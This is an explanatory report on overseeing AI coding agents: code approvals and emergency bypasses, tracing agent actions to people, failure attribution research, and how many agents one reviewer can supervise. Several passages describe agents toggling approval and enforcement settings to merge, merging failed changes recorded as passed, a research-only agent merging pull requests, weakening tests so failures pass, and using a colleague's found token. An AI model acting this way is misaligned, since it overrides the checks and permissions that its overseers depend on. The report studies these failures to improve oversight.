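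An approval also needs to apply to the code the company merges. SLSA requires reviewers to approve the final revision, including anything added during review. At Bashi AI, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals in less than three weeks because the code had changed after the reviewer approved it. It was set to do this only for changes going into the main and production branches. On 14 October an agent merged seven pull requests into working branches in 58 seconds, and six of them had approvals for earlier versions and no test run on the new one. The combined change, 1,325 lines across 56 files, got a fresh approval before it reached the main code. The team intended this process, but it meant one reviewer had to approve eight separate changes in a single step.

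### Emergencies and bypasses

Sometimes waiting for an approval does more harm than skipping it. If the payment service is down at night, the engineer on call may need to restore the old limit before anyone else is awake to approve the change. Companies allow for this with an emergency procedure or a bypass list of people, teams or programs that may merge changes without meeting the usual conditions.

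A later review can find a bad emergency change before it does more harm, but it can't prevent the first harm or give immediate protection against a thief, and the reviewer can no longer simply refuse the change. It can make the person who used the bypass explain the decision, but only if somebody carries out the review. In the days before Bashi AI enforced its rule consistently, 17 merges into its main and production branches broke it, most of them during work on an urgent security problem. A reviewer later approved 13 of them but never approved the other four.

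Agents made the bypass very easy to use. On 29 September a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. During the security work, the company's merge script turned off enforcement for administrators before each merge and turned it back on afterwards. Agents using the lead's account made every change to these protections that Manji found in the saved sessions. That account could approve, merge and change the rules.

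Switching off the approval rule also switched off GitHub's test requirement, so only the merge script could block changes that hadn't passed their tests. On 1 October the script checked the wrong status and merged four changes, recording them as having passed. Three had failed, and the fourth had no test run that started before the merge.

An agent that works through an account on a bypass list can use the bypass too, whatever its instructions. Earlier, at the same company, an agent told only to do research and report had merged two pull requests. Separate credentials would have been more reliable than instructions, because an agent's account can be allowed to propose and even merge changes without being allowed to alter or ignore the rules. Companies also have a reason to keep exceptions rare under SLSA. If a company suspends a control, it must restart its record of continuous enforcement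 from a new revision, so it can't claim an unbroken history of two-party review.

Emergency changes don't seem to fail more often than others, at least where firms expect to need them. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) studied technology changes at a sample of financial firms in 2019. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, 1.5 per cent of emergency changes caused an incident, compared with 1.6 per cent of all changes. The FCA suggested that firms may have been more alert to the risks in an emergency. Emergency changes may also have been smaller or simpler, so the figures don't show that skipping approval is harmless. DORA recommends making the ordinary process fast and reliable enough to use in emergencies too.

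### Whether approvals prevent failures

For decades, many companies sent important changes to a change advisory board, a committee outside the team that made the change. DORA's *State of DevOps 2019*, the best-known study of whether this helps, found no evidence that more formal external review was associated with a lower rate of failed changes. Additional approvals were associated with slower delivery and with larger, less frequent releases, which probably carry more risk because more can go wrong at once. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* reports that organisations with formal external approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers.

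The 2019 finding came years before coding agents and rests on a survey. DORA's *Survey Questions* lists statements for respondents to rate, including one about whether a senior manager must approve all significant changes. The answers can show that approval boards and poor performance tend to occur together, but not that the boards cause the poor performance. A company may have added its board because it kept having outages. The study measured outside boards, so it gives no reason to drop review by a knowledgeable colleague.

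The FCA's figures also raise doubts about boards. In 2019, boards approved more than 90 per cent of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms they didn't reject any, according to HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021). Major changes still caused incidents 3.8 per cent of the time, more than twice the overall rate. A high approval rate could mean that teams prepared their proposals well or withdrew weak ones early, but it's hard to count a board that never refuses as a second check. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* reports the FCA's suggestion that boards may act more like flight control, coordinating changes so that they don't collide. The FCA also found that changes were more successful at firms with strong governance and risk management, so it wasn't arguing against oversight in general.

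More recent work on external approvals mostly concerns speed. Octopus Deploy, which sells deployment software, found that approval chains that included the team's own manager performed better than single-step approvals without that manager, apparently because other departments responded faster to requests a manager had already checked. The finding may help a company that can't avoid external approval, but it doesn't show that the approvals catch more faults.

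The evidence for peer review of changes is somewhat better. Farrag and Saber cite research by McIntosh and colleagues on three open-source projects, which found more defects after release in components whose changes had little review participation, including approvals without discussion. This too is a correlation, and neglected components may have more defects for other reasons. But it fits what the engineers at Bashi AI reported, that the useful part of a review is the testing and discussion behind it.

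DORA recommends peer review during development, supported by automated tests and by monitoring that detects failures quickly. Tests are valuable here because they don't necessarily make the same mistakes as a model. For the payment service, a simple check could multiply the number of copies by the connection limit for each copy, and block the merge because the result, 800, exceeds the database's limit of 500. It would catch this fault every time, however many changes the agents submitted. Someone on the payments team would need to know the database limit to write the check, but only once, and nobody would have to remember it for each later pull request.

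Agents can weaken the tests that their changes must pass. GitHub warns reviewers that an agent whose change fails may delete a test, skip a check or alter a command so that the failure no longer counts. It advises them to block any such change unless there is an explicit justification. Changes to the tests therefore need an approver whom the operator doesn't control.

DORA's advice also leaves open who counts as a peer. Another engineer on the operator's team would satisfy most peer-review rules, but someone from the payments team would be more likely to remember the database's limit. DORA objects to boards because people far from a change may not understand its effects. That objection doesn't apply to the team that runs the service, even though that team is separate from the operator's.

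## How an agent's action is traced to a person

Nobody on the payments team saw the pull request, so after the outage the team has to find out who changed the connection limit. Attribution means linking a recorded action to the agent that performed it and to the person the agent acted for. The change passed through several systems on its way to production, so the company has plenty of records to search. But those systems store different identities, and some don't identify either the agent or the person.

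### Six records of one change

The agent product keeps a session log, which contains the engineer's instructions, the files the agent read and the commands it ran. This log is normally the only place where a manager could see both what the engineer asked for and when the agent settled on 40. It is easy to lose because it may be stored on the engineer's own computer or on the vendor's servers, outside the company's central logs.

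The agent saves its edit as a commit, a recorded set of changes in the version-control system Git. Every commit has an author's name and email address, but Git doesn't check them, so the software that makes the commit can enter any name and address. It can also name a co-author in a trailer, a line at the end of the commit message. Farrag and Saber found no standard trailer for agents in GitHub's attribution pages or Git's documentation. Claude Code adds a trailer naming the model as co-author, but users can remove it in the settings, so a missing trailer doesn't show that a person wrote the code.

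A digital signature is harder to fake. The signer creates it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the commit hasn't changed since. Cursor's cloud agents sign all their commits, and GitHub displays a badge showing that they came from Cursor. The badge doesn't show which employee asked for the work. If an agent on the engineer's laptop can use the engineer's signing key, its commits carry a valid signature from the engineer.

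The pull request shows which accounts opened, reviewed, approved and merged the change. GitHub's audit log records many of the same events for administrators. It also has a field that marks whether the actor was an AI agent and another that identifies the agent's session. According to Farrag and Saber, GitHub's list of events includes the session identifier only for the creation of a pull request, so an administrator looking at the merge or the approval has to find the session through the pull request.

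The last record is the cloud provider's log. AWS CloudTrail, for example, records the role used for each request and a session name chosen when a person or program assumed that role. In the payment example, the company's deployment tool made the request, so the log identifies the tool's role but not the agent or the engineer. If an agent on a laptop had used the engineer's administrator role to change production directly, its ordinary terminal commands would look the same in the log as commands the engineer had typed.

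| Record | Agent has its own service account | Agent uses the engineer's account |
|---|---|---|
| Session log | Usually both | Usually both |
| Commit author | Agent, sometimes with the engineer as co-author | Engineer, sometimes with the agent as co-author |
| Signature | Holder of the signing key, which may be the vendor | Engineer, if the agent can use the engineer's key |
| Pull request | Agent | Engineer |
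| Platform audit log | Agent's account | Engineer's account |
| Cloud log after automatic deployment | Deployment tool | Deployment tool |

If all ten agents share one service account, the commit and the pull request no longer show which agent raised the limit.

To trace the outage to the engineer, someone has to connect the records. They start with the deployment tool's request in the cloud log, look up the release it belonged to, and find the commit in that release that changed the connection limit. The commit leads to the pull request, the pull request to the agent's session, and the session to the engineer. This is quick if every system stores an identifier from the one before. For example, Copilot's commit messages link to the session log. If a link is missing, they have to match events by time, which is unreliable when ten agents were working in the same minute.

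### Agents as authors, and agents under a person's name

Of the four tools that Farrag and Saber compared, Copilot's cloud agent and Devin put the agent's name on the code, while Claude Code replies to reviewers from the person's own account and adds a label. Comments that a user writes through Devin's review page, however, appear under the user's GitHub identity. Cursor signs its agents' commits but doesn't document whether the agent or the person is listed as the author.

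Naming the agent as author is accurate and lets the platform apply special rules to agents, but a manager who finds only a bot's name still has to look for a person. Posting under the person's account identifies the person, but creates a worse problem because nobody can tell from the account name what the person personally did. The approvals that agents submitted at Bashi AI had this problem. A label in the text helps a human reader, but a program that counts approvals will probably count them by account.

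Scheduled agents complicate tracing further. A Cursor automation runs with the credentials of the employee who configured it until the team takes ownership, then uses a service account shared by the whole team. Farrag and Saber found no page confirming that GitHub would mark that shared account as an agent. The same automation could therefore appear in the log as one employee in March and as an unexplained team account in April.

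If a company can choose, giving each agent its own account and recording the operator in a second field seems clearly better than recording only one of them. The difficulty is getting every system to record both.

### Tokens that carry two identities

OAuth, a widely used standard for giving software limited access on someone's behalf, already has a way to do this. In 2020 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, published an extension, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), that distinguishes impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, the agent gets a token that identifies only the engineer, so the system receiving it can't tell the agent from the engineer. Under delegation, the token identifies both.

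Suppose an agent needs to edit the payment service's settings for the engineer. The agent's software sends the company's login server two tokens, one representing the engineer and one representing the agent. The server checks them, decides whether this agent may act for this engineer, and issues a new token. A shortened version might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "sub": "engineer-31",
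  "aud": "payment-settings",
  "scope": "settings:write",
  "act": { "sub": "coding-agent-07" }
}
```

The issuer ("iss") is the login server, and the audience ("aud") is the system that should accept the token. The subject ("sub") is the engineer whose authority the agent is using, and the actor ("act") is the agent. If the settings system logs the subject and actor with each edit, a manager can see that agent 07 made a change for engineer 31. The system can also apply a stricter rule when the token contains an actor claim, such as blocking agents from changing settings that the engineer can change directly.

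Agents can pass work to other agents, and the claim allows for that by nesting. If agent 07 hands the edit to agent 12, the token can list agent 12 as the current actor and agent 07 inside it as the earlier one:

```json
"act": {
  "sub": "coding-agent-12",
  "act": { "sub": "coding-agent-07" }
}
```

Under RFC 8693, the receiving system should base its access decision only on the subject and the current actor. Earlier actors are recorded only for information, so the standard won't by itself stop a request that came through an untrustworthy agent earlier in the chain. The record is still enough to trace an incident.

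The login server may leave the actor out of the token, and a system that receives the actor claim may not log it. The token proves only that the agent could use the engineer's authority. It doesn't contain the ticket, so it can't show whether the engineer asked for a limit of 40. In the payment example, both names would have been lost at deployment unless the company had copied them into the release record.

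Farrag and Saber describe an identity token for Cursor's cloud agents that other systems can verify and that expires after five minutes. This credential is strong but narrow. It identifies the agent's run as a whole, and any process on the agent's virtual machine that can reach the right connection can request one. The token is also sent with outgoing requests but not attached to the commit.

Standards bodies have begun to address agents. An IETF draft by Senarath and Dissanayaka (2025), *On-Behalf-Of User Authorization for AI Agents*, would let an application name the agent when it asks the user for consent, and then record the agent in the token as the actor. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a common login standard, argued in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) that agents should use delegated authority instead of impersonating users. It considered existing standards adequate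 for simple uses inside one organisation, but much less so for long chains of delegation or agents that cross company boundaries. In the US, NIST's cybersecurity centre proposed a demonstration project in a February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and asked, among other things, how to tie an agent's actions to a human's authorisation. None of the three documents is a finished standard that a company could require its vendors to meet.

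### Who signs for an AI-assisted Linux patch

Anyone who submits a patch to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, must add a "Signed-off-by" line with their name to certify that they have the right to contribute the code under the project's licence. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids agents to add that line, because only humans can legally make the certification. The person who submits AI-generated code must review all of it, check that it complies with the licence, add their own sign-off and take "full responsibility for the contribution".

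The kernel developers have had much more trouble recording the AI's part. The Linux 7.0 kernel documentation asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line with the agent's name and the model's version. Corbet (2026) recalled on the kernel's mailing list that the line was meant to help developers find a model's patches if a court ruled against that model over copyright, or if the model turned out to favour a particular kind of security flaw. Corbet didn't know whether it would prove useful in either case. In July, Brauner (2026) replaced the model's name with the word "LLM", arguing in the patch that the names gave software companies free advertising and developers little information.

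By October some developers wanted to drop the line. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10 per cent of 18,533 commits in the coming release included it, although developers believed AI use was much more common. Many contributors didn't know about the requirement and others ignored it, so a maintainer couldn't infer anything from a missing line. The current Linux kernel documentation no longer contains the requirement. According to an account quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), maintainers still want to know how a patch was produced, but they want this explained in the cover letter sent with it, not in the permanent change log. LPAR objects that this will make it hard to determine whether AI-generated code introduced a defect.

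Tracing an action with cryptographic signatures is difficult. Blake (2026) proposed an optional "Acted-By" trailer backed by signatures, then withdrew it in April. Kernel developers send patches by email, and maintainers apply them to code that has since changed, which would have made most of the signatures invalid. Companies can have a milder version of this problem when their platform combines several commits into one when merging, because the new commit doesn't inherit the old signatures.

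A company could copy the sign-off rule quite easily, and it would at least put a human name on every change. The rule depends on honesty, since a sign-off is a line of text that an agent could type. It works in the kernel partly because the maintainers who pass a patch along add their own sign-offs. The engineer in the payment example could have signed for the new limit in good faith, and still nobody who knew about the database would have signed.

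### What the documented records leave out

Farrag and Saber examined how far the records that vendors describe would let a company answer questions about responsibility later. They archived 121 items in August 2026, 107 of them distinct documents, and revised their analysis in September. The collection covers the product documentation for the four coding agents, GitHub's controls on changes, and 18 policy documents from seven providers. Their study extends work by Treude, who read the terms of service but did not compare them with the products.

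They divided the work into nine events: assigning the task, approving a plan, writing the change, opening the pull request, running checks, reviewing, approving, merging and deploying. For each tool and event, they recorded who is allowed to act, who acts and under what identity, who must check the work, who is responsible under the terms, and what record remains.

Several providers' terms require the user to check what the agent produces. Across all 36 combinations of tool and event, Farrag and Saber found no documented record showing that anyone had done so. GitHub's audit log stores an approval and a comment-only review as the same kind of event, with no field to distinguish them. GitHub holds back automatic workflows on an agent's pull request until someone with write access clicks a button. GitHub tells that person in its documentation to read the code first, but the button works and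 the record is the same whether or not they do.

The terms don't help fill the gap. Farrag and Saber searched the 18 policy documents for words naming the nine events and found none for five of them. Words for the other four appeared 70 times, but always in another sense, such as the "assignment" of a contract. The terms make the user responsible for the agent's output as a whole, but don't mention the review or the merge, where a user might check it.

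Tracing an action also gets harder with time, because logs expire. GitHub keeps audit-log entries for 180 days, but Git events, such as pushes of code, for only seven. Farrag and Saber conclude that seven months after a merge, the published record can't show who endorsed the change and on what basis. The claim about who endorsed it seems too strong, because the pull request normally still shows who approved it. They are right that the record can't show the basis for the approval, but it couldn't on the first day either. A company that wants to keep the audit log for longer has to copy it elsewhere before it expires.

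Farrag did the original classification alone, and an independent second coder then repeated part of it without seeing Farrag's answers. They agreed on 12 of 13 decisions about whether a control blocks work until a check happens. Chance alone would have produced about 60 per cent agreement, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is about 0.81. They agreed on 11 of 12 decisions about whether a person performs the check, for a kappa of 0.75. Both values are good, but they are imprecise because they are based on so few decisions. The 95 per cent interval for the first runs from 0.44 to 1.

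Both disagreements concerned the same GitHub rule, which the second coder couldn't find in the archive. The page was missing because its address had returned an error. A more serious reason for caution is that later readers refuted five of eight claims that some feature was undocumented, each time by finding the relevant page. The main finding is also a claim that something is missing, and Farrag and Saber advise readers to weigh it against that record. The refutations show that vendors' documentation is large and that one careful reader will miss things.

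The study also describes only what vendors had published on one date, not what companies do or what the products store without documenting it. It leaves out OpenAI's Codex, Google's Jules and Amazon's Kiro. It includes no incident in which a missing record prevented anyone from assigning responsibility, and it doesn't claim that the gap has caused harm.

A record of checking is worth keeping if it includes what the approver checked the change against. Reading a diff leaves no natural trace, and a compulsory box marked "I have read this" would soon mean very little. But the reviews that the engineers at Bashi AI found useful involved a test, which can be recorded. If an approver had been required to write down what they compared the new limit with, they would have had to name the database's limit or admit that they hadn't looked it up.

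### Finding the agent that made the mistake

Even complete records don't show which step went wrong. If one agent interprets the ticket, another edits the file and a third reviews it, all three will appear in the logs of the failed change. Reading those logs takes a person a long time, so researchers are building systems to do it, a task called automated failure attribution.

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the usual task. A system is given a log that lists, in order, the outputs of a group of agents that produced a wrong result. It has to find the earliest step whose error ultimately caused the failure, which human annotators have already marked. Step accuracy is the share of logs in which the system picks exactly that step, and agent accuracy is the share in which it picks any step by the right agent. If an editing agent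 acted at steps 4, 9 and 15 and made its mistake at step 9, the answer "step 15" counts as correct for agent accuracy but not for step accuracy.

Identifying the agent that caused a failure is easier than identifying the step that caused it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a widely used benchmark with logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The paper's best results were 53.5 per cent accuracy for the agent and 14.2 per cent for the step. Newer methods have improved on these results. On both parts of the same benchmark, the method in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026) had the best step accuracy of those compared, but every method was still markedly worse at finding the step than the agent. The new method also became less accurate at identifying the agent on some longer logs, which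 matters because work on production systems can produce very long logs.

Scores also depend on the test's rules. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports an additional measure that counts an answer as correct if it is within a fixed number of steps of the right one. That is reasonable if a person will read the surrounding steps, but too lenient for deciding whether the editor or the reviewer was at fault. *BLADE* (2026) does not give the systems it compares the correct answer to the original task. This is closer to a real investigation, where nobody has that answer.

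The definition is a problem for the payment outage because the tool must choose a step, and every step is an agent's output. It can't attribute the outage to the ticket's omission of the database's limit, or to the company's decision to let an operator approve the work of the operator's own agents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) drew on 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner records and found that many apparent model failures originate elsewhere in the system around the model. A tool that always attributes failure to an agent will be wrong about such cases, however high its score. At present these tools can suggest where an investigator should start reading, but their answers are far too unreliable to use against an employee.

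### Whose agent acted, and who should answer

When the same engineer directs all ten agents, finding the faulty one helps the company fix its instructions or replace it, but doesn't change who the manager talks to. Finding the faulty agent matters more when several employees' agents contribute to one change. The company then needs to identify the step that went wrong and reliably trace the agent that took it to its operator.

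That link only establishes whose agent acted. In the payment example, a perfect record would lead to the engineer, who should explain the task they set and the approval they gave. The record alone wouldn't make the engineer accountable for the tool team's approval rule or the executive's decision to allow agents on payment systems. Jarmak advises companies to assign responsibility only where control exists, and an operator doesn't control another team's settings.

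Sometimes the name in the log doesn't even identify the agent's operator. If an agent finds a token belonging to its operator's colleague in a file and uses it, the log will show the colleague's name. The colleague didn't start the agent, but may have to explain why the token was there. If an engineer configures a scheduled agent and then moves to another team, the agent's later changes may still appear under that engineer's name, although somebody else has taken over the work and may not know the agent exists.

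Farrag and Saber relate this to what the researcher Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human takes the blame for a system they had little power to control. Detailed attribution could make that more likely, because it quickly supplies a name, usually the operator's. The vendor's terms can seem to support blaming the operator because they make "the user" responsible, but the user in such a contract is normally the company.

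A manager also needs to know who owned the payment service on the day of the change, and who had set the approval rule and the agent's access. None of that is in the agent's session log or its token. Companies often keep a list of code owners in the repository, where Git preserves old versions, so the payments team is easy to identify months later. Finding out who last changed the approval settings may require the platform's audit log, which GitHub keeps for 180 days.

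## How many agents one person can supervise

The records of the payment outage show that an engineer running ten agents approved a change without checking the database's limit. A manager could reasonably ask why. The engineer could reply that there wasn't time, and simple arithmetic suggests this may well be true.

### The arithmetic of a working day

The time an operator needs for review depends on three numbers:

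hours of review per day = agents × changes per agent per day × hours per review

If ten agents each make three changes a day and a proper review takes 20 minutes, the engineer needs ten hours a day to review all 30 changes, not counting time spent writing tasks and answering the agents' questions. An engineer with four hours a day for review can cover 12 changes, the output of four agents. The table shows how many agents' work fits into four hours under other assumptions.

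| Changes per agent per day | 5 minutes per review | 20 minutes per review | 60 minutes per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 agents | 12 agents | 4 agents |
| 3 | 16 agents | 4 agents | 1 agent |
| 10 | 4 agents | 1 agent | None |

Twenty minutes isn't long to review a large change. Manji's example of an ordinary change at Bashi AI, a pull request close to the median size for its group, changed 922 lines, so a 20-minute review would have to cover 46 lines a minute. The payment change was a single number, but a reviewer who had to look up the database's limit and count the copies of the service might also have needed 20 minutes.

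Robotics researchers worked on a similar problem long before coding agents existed. They call the number of robots one operator can run at once the "fan-out". Its simplest formula uses neglect time, which is how long a robot can work usefully without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the operator then has to spend on it:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

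If an agent makes three changes in an eight-hour day and each change needs a 20-minute review, the agent works for 140 minutes between reviews. The fan-out, or the number of agents one operator can supervise, is then (140 + 20) ÷ 20, or eight, if the operator reviews all day. More elaborate versions of the formula give lower numbers because they include the time a robot can spend waiting while the operator deals with another one, and the time the operator needs to remember what each robot was doing.

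Under this formula, one person can supervise fewer agents when the agents work faster, unless the reviews also get shorter. If an agent finishes its work in 70 minutes instead of 140, the fan-out drops from 8 to 4.5.

### When the work doesn't fit

Suppose the engineer has four hours a day to review 30 new changes. They could review 12 properly and leave the rest in a queue, which grows by 18 a day and reaches 90 by the end of the week. They could give all 30 changes eight minutes each. Or they could review 12 and merge the other 18 unread.

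The company's rules influence whether an overloaded engineer merges changes unread, lets them queue, or reviews them faster. If every merge needs a person's approval, the engineer can't openly merge unread changes, so the queue grows or reviews get quicker. A manager can see a growing queue, but the approval looks the same whether the review took eight minutes or 20.

Delays become a problem well before reviews fill the operator's working day. In the simplest standard queueing model, where changes arrive at random and some take much longer to review than others, the average wait is the average review time multiplied by u ÷ (1 − u), where u is the share of the operator's time spent reviewing. If reviews average 20 minutes, a change waits an average of 80 minutes when the operator is busy 80 per cent of the time, and more than six hours at 95 per cent. An operator whose agents are all waiting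 will be tempted to rush the reviews.

Merges at Bashi AI rose from 45 to 129 a week after the company began working under its approval rule, and the median time from opening a pull request to merging it rose from 1 hour to almost 22. Manji doesn't attribute the delay to review, because in the same weeks the company also started merging changes one at a time, reorganised its tests and cleared a backlog. On days when one of the two engineers approved anything, the median was 6.5 approvals. At 20 minutes per review, that would take a little over two hours, which looks manageable, but nobody recorded how long the reviews took.

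### What the measurements can show

The largest set of figures comes from Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring engineering teams. *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) uses two years of records from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams, and compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. From the low-use to the high-use quarters, pull requests merged without review by either a person or an agent rose by 31.3 per cent, the median wait for a first review rose by 157 per cent, and the median time in review rose by 442 per cent.

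The arithmetic predicts longer waits and more unreviewed merges when reviewers are overloaded. Faros AI puts more emphasis on the code, which it thinks is often not ready for review when it arrives. Both explanations could be true. Each developer was dealing with 67 per cent more pull requests a day, and the average pull request was 51 per cent larger.

These figures describe developers using AI tools more than operators supervising ten agents, since agents that started work on their own opened fewer than 1 per cent of the pull requests. The comparison has no control group, so anything else that changed while AI use was generally rising over the two years may have contributed. The 31.3 per cent increase in unreviewed merges is relative, which would mean a rise from 10 per cent of merges to about 13 per cent, for example. Time in review is elapsed time, so it includes hours when nobody was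 reading.

Amplifying's *Autonomy*, an index of agents' visible work, found a human reviewer on 55.7 per cent of 230 merged agent pull requests from public GitHub projects in May and early June 2026. The projects belonged to organisations or had at least ten stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark. In a second sample of 268, from mid-July to mid-August, 45.5 per cent had a human reviewer.

The samples are too small to show whether human review fell sharply over the summer or barely changed. The true fall could be anywhere from about 1 to 19 percentage points, even if the samples were otherwise comparable, and they probably weren't. The second table includes an agent the first doesn't list, ZCode, with a review rate of 13.3 per cent. Cursor's rate fell from 87.5 to 70.7 per cent, while Claude Code's rose from 33.3 to 44.4. Amplifying labels the index a preview and warns that its numbers can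 change.

Counting reviewers doesn't show whether their reviews had any effect. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) looked for visible effects in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*. They took agents' pull requests from popular open-source projects, excluded those with no human comment, and read a sample that included 364 merged ones. In 28 of these, the agent revised its work after a reviewer gave feedback, and in another 28 a reviewer changed the code directly. Together, these were 15.4 per cent of the merged pull requests in the sample. Another 79.1 per cent showed neither kind of involvement, and the remaining 5.5 per cent were unclear.

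The 79.1 per cent would include both reviewers who checked carefully and found nothing wrong and reviewers who never opened the file. The rate also varied widely by product, with reviewers visibly intervening in 29 of 49 merged pull requests by Copilot but only 1 of 167 by OpenAI's Codex. Peralta and colleagues suspect that the projects' own review habits explain part of this difference.

People don't always review each other's code either. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* compares agents' and people's pull requests in the same projects, and its counts imply that a person took part in reviewing about 30 per cent of the agents' and 31 per cent of the people's. However, about 26 per cent of human review comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2 per cent on people's. Someone who types "fix the failing test" has looked at the pull request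 but may not have judged the code.

None of these studies can detect a person who read a change and left no trace, which matters most for operators. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) reports that pull requests from Claude Code, Codex and, in most cases, Cursor appear under the developer's own account. An operator who reads Claude Code's work before submitting it is therefore recorded as the author, and GitHub lists no reviewer. That may explain some of the gap between Claude Code and Copilot in Amplifying's samples, but it can't explain all of it. Devin uses a bot account, as Copilot does, yet only 32 per cent of its pull requests in the second sample had a human reviewer.

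### Answering prompts all day

Operators also supervise agents while the agents work, by answering permission prompts, and the product can record every decision. Anthropic reported in its engineering article on auto mode that users accepted 93 per cent of prompts, and by August 2026 it reported 97 per cent.

If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user would accept 97 of them, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers provides better evidence. The testers caught about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. They weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than an engineer with access to a payment system, so both rates may be lower than they would be in real work. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, since an operator with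 ten agents could reach 50 prompts in a morning.

Psychologists call the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking "automation bias". *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) summarises earlier findings that people monitor automation less closely when they are busy with other tasks, and that they pay less attention to repeated warnings over time. Running several agents creates both competing tasks and repeated warnings. Developers who found an agent's code unfamiliar and hard to review sometimes took passing tests as evidence that the code was correct.

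Fatigue and deadlines may matter as much as misplaced trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may show only that people need to keep working, not that they trust the agent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 80 of them, the user had set the agent to act without asking, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. At 200 prompts per session and ten seconds per prompt, answering ten agents would take the operator more than five and a half hours a day, on top of the ten hours of code review.

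In 31 of the reports, the prompt contained too little information for the user to judge the request. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the script do whatever its author wrote. More time per prompt wouldn't help much in such cases unless the user opened the script.

People seem to be more critical when an agent asks them to approve a whole plan rather than a single action. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of permission prompts. Some of those rejections are probably matters of taste. Still, an engineer might be more likely to think about the database when reviewing one plan to "raise the connection limit to 40" than when answering 50 prompts about individual commands. People also appear to supervise differently as they gain experience. According to *From Delegation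 to Action Approval*, experienced users turn on automatic approval more often than beginners do, but interrupt their agents more often too.

### Large teams of agents with few people

Some projects already use far more agents than one person could supervise by reading their output. In August 2026, a small team at Anthropic had dozens of agents write a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The agents worked for eleven days, largely on their own. Anthropic says that people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement but wrote no mathematics, and that the agents checked each other's statements. The result was 13 million lines long, according to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group behind the platform the agents used. Someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need more than 450 working days to finish it.

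Nobody has to check the proof, because a program called Lean checked every step. Anthropic also used a second program to confirm that the agents had proved the theorem as mathematicians normally state it, not an easier variant. In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) described 1,000 agents reproducing the proof with a shared database and several layers of safety controls.

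Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how one researcher assigned 16 agents to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, without active human intervention, the agents produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux kernel.

These projects show that a few people can direct a great many agents if software can check whether the result is right. A proof can be checked against an exact statement, and a compiler can be tested by whether it builds Linux. The payment service's ticket about slow payments didn't define a correct connection limit, so a program couldn't check whether the limit was right. A mistake in the payment service can also stop customers from paying while the agents try again, which a failed proof doesn't do.

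*Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) gives the example closest to ordinary software work. Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer working alone, runs 20 to 30 agents and ships around 40 pull requests a day. Reviewing them at 20 minutes each would take more than 13 hours, and Chen has largely stopped doing it. He writes detailed plans, uses an automated gate to check the code, and steps in when an agent gets stuck. Osmani thinks this makes sense for Chen, who has no large team and no decade-old system to protect, but expects a team serving many users would have more incidents if it copied him.

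### The responsibility vacuum

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, describe what happens to responsibility when approvals outpace understanding. In their terms, someone has authority over a decision if they have the formal right to make it and the organisation recognises them as the person who did. They have capacity if, in the time available, they can work out what the decision does and how it might fail, well enough to answer for it. A responsibility vacuum exists when a decision has gone ahead and nobody had both:

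Vacuum(D) ⇔ Occurred(D) and, for every E, not (Authority(E, D) and Capacity(E, D))

Here D is the decision and E is any person or body involved. The payment outage fits the definition well. Everyone had followed the company's procedure, but the engineer with authority to approve the new limit didn't know enough about the database. The payments team knew about the database, but nobody asked for its consent.

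Suppose agents generate G decisions a day and human reviewers can properly verify H. In the example with four hours for review, G is 30 and H is 12. A company can raise G by starting more agents, but it can raise H only by adding reviewers, and at best in proportion. Once G exceeds H by some factor τ, reviewers stop judging the changes and approve them on signs such as a passing test, which Romanchuk and Bondar call "ritual review". Better tools and training can raise this threshold, but a company can still exceed it by adding more agents.

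The arithmetic is hard to dispute, since for any number of reviewers, some number of agents will overwhelm them. But Romanchuk and Bondar offer no data and no value for τ, so their argument doesn't show how many companies have reached that point. Some large companies surely have. Manji cites a report by Anthropic that it merges more than 30,000 changes a day. Reviewing 30,000 changes at 20 minutes each would take 1,250 people eight hours a day. According to the same report, Anthropic's engineers review the intent of a change and don't read every line.

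Romanchuk and Bondar also claim that review fails suddenly once the load passes the threshold, but they assert this more than they demonstrate it. The testers in Anthropic's experiment were already missing most dangerous commands at the start of the session, and they caught fewer as it went on. That looks like poor attention getting worse rather than a sudden failure, although answering prompts isn't the same task as reviewing code.

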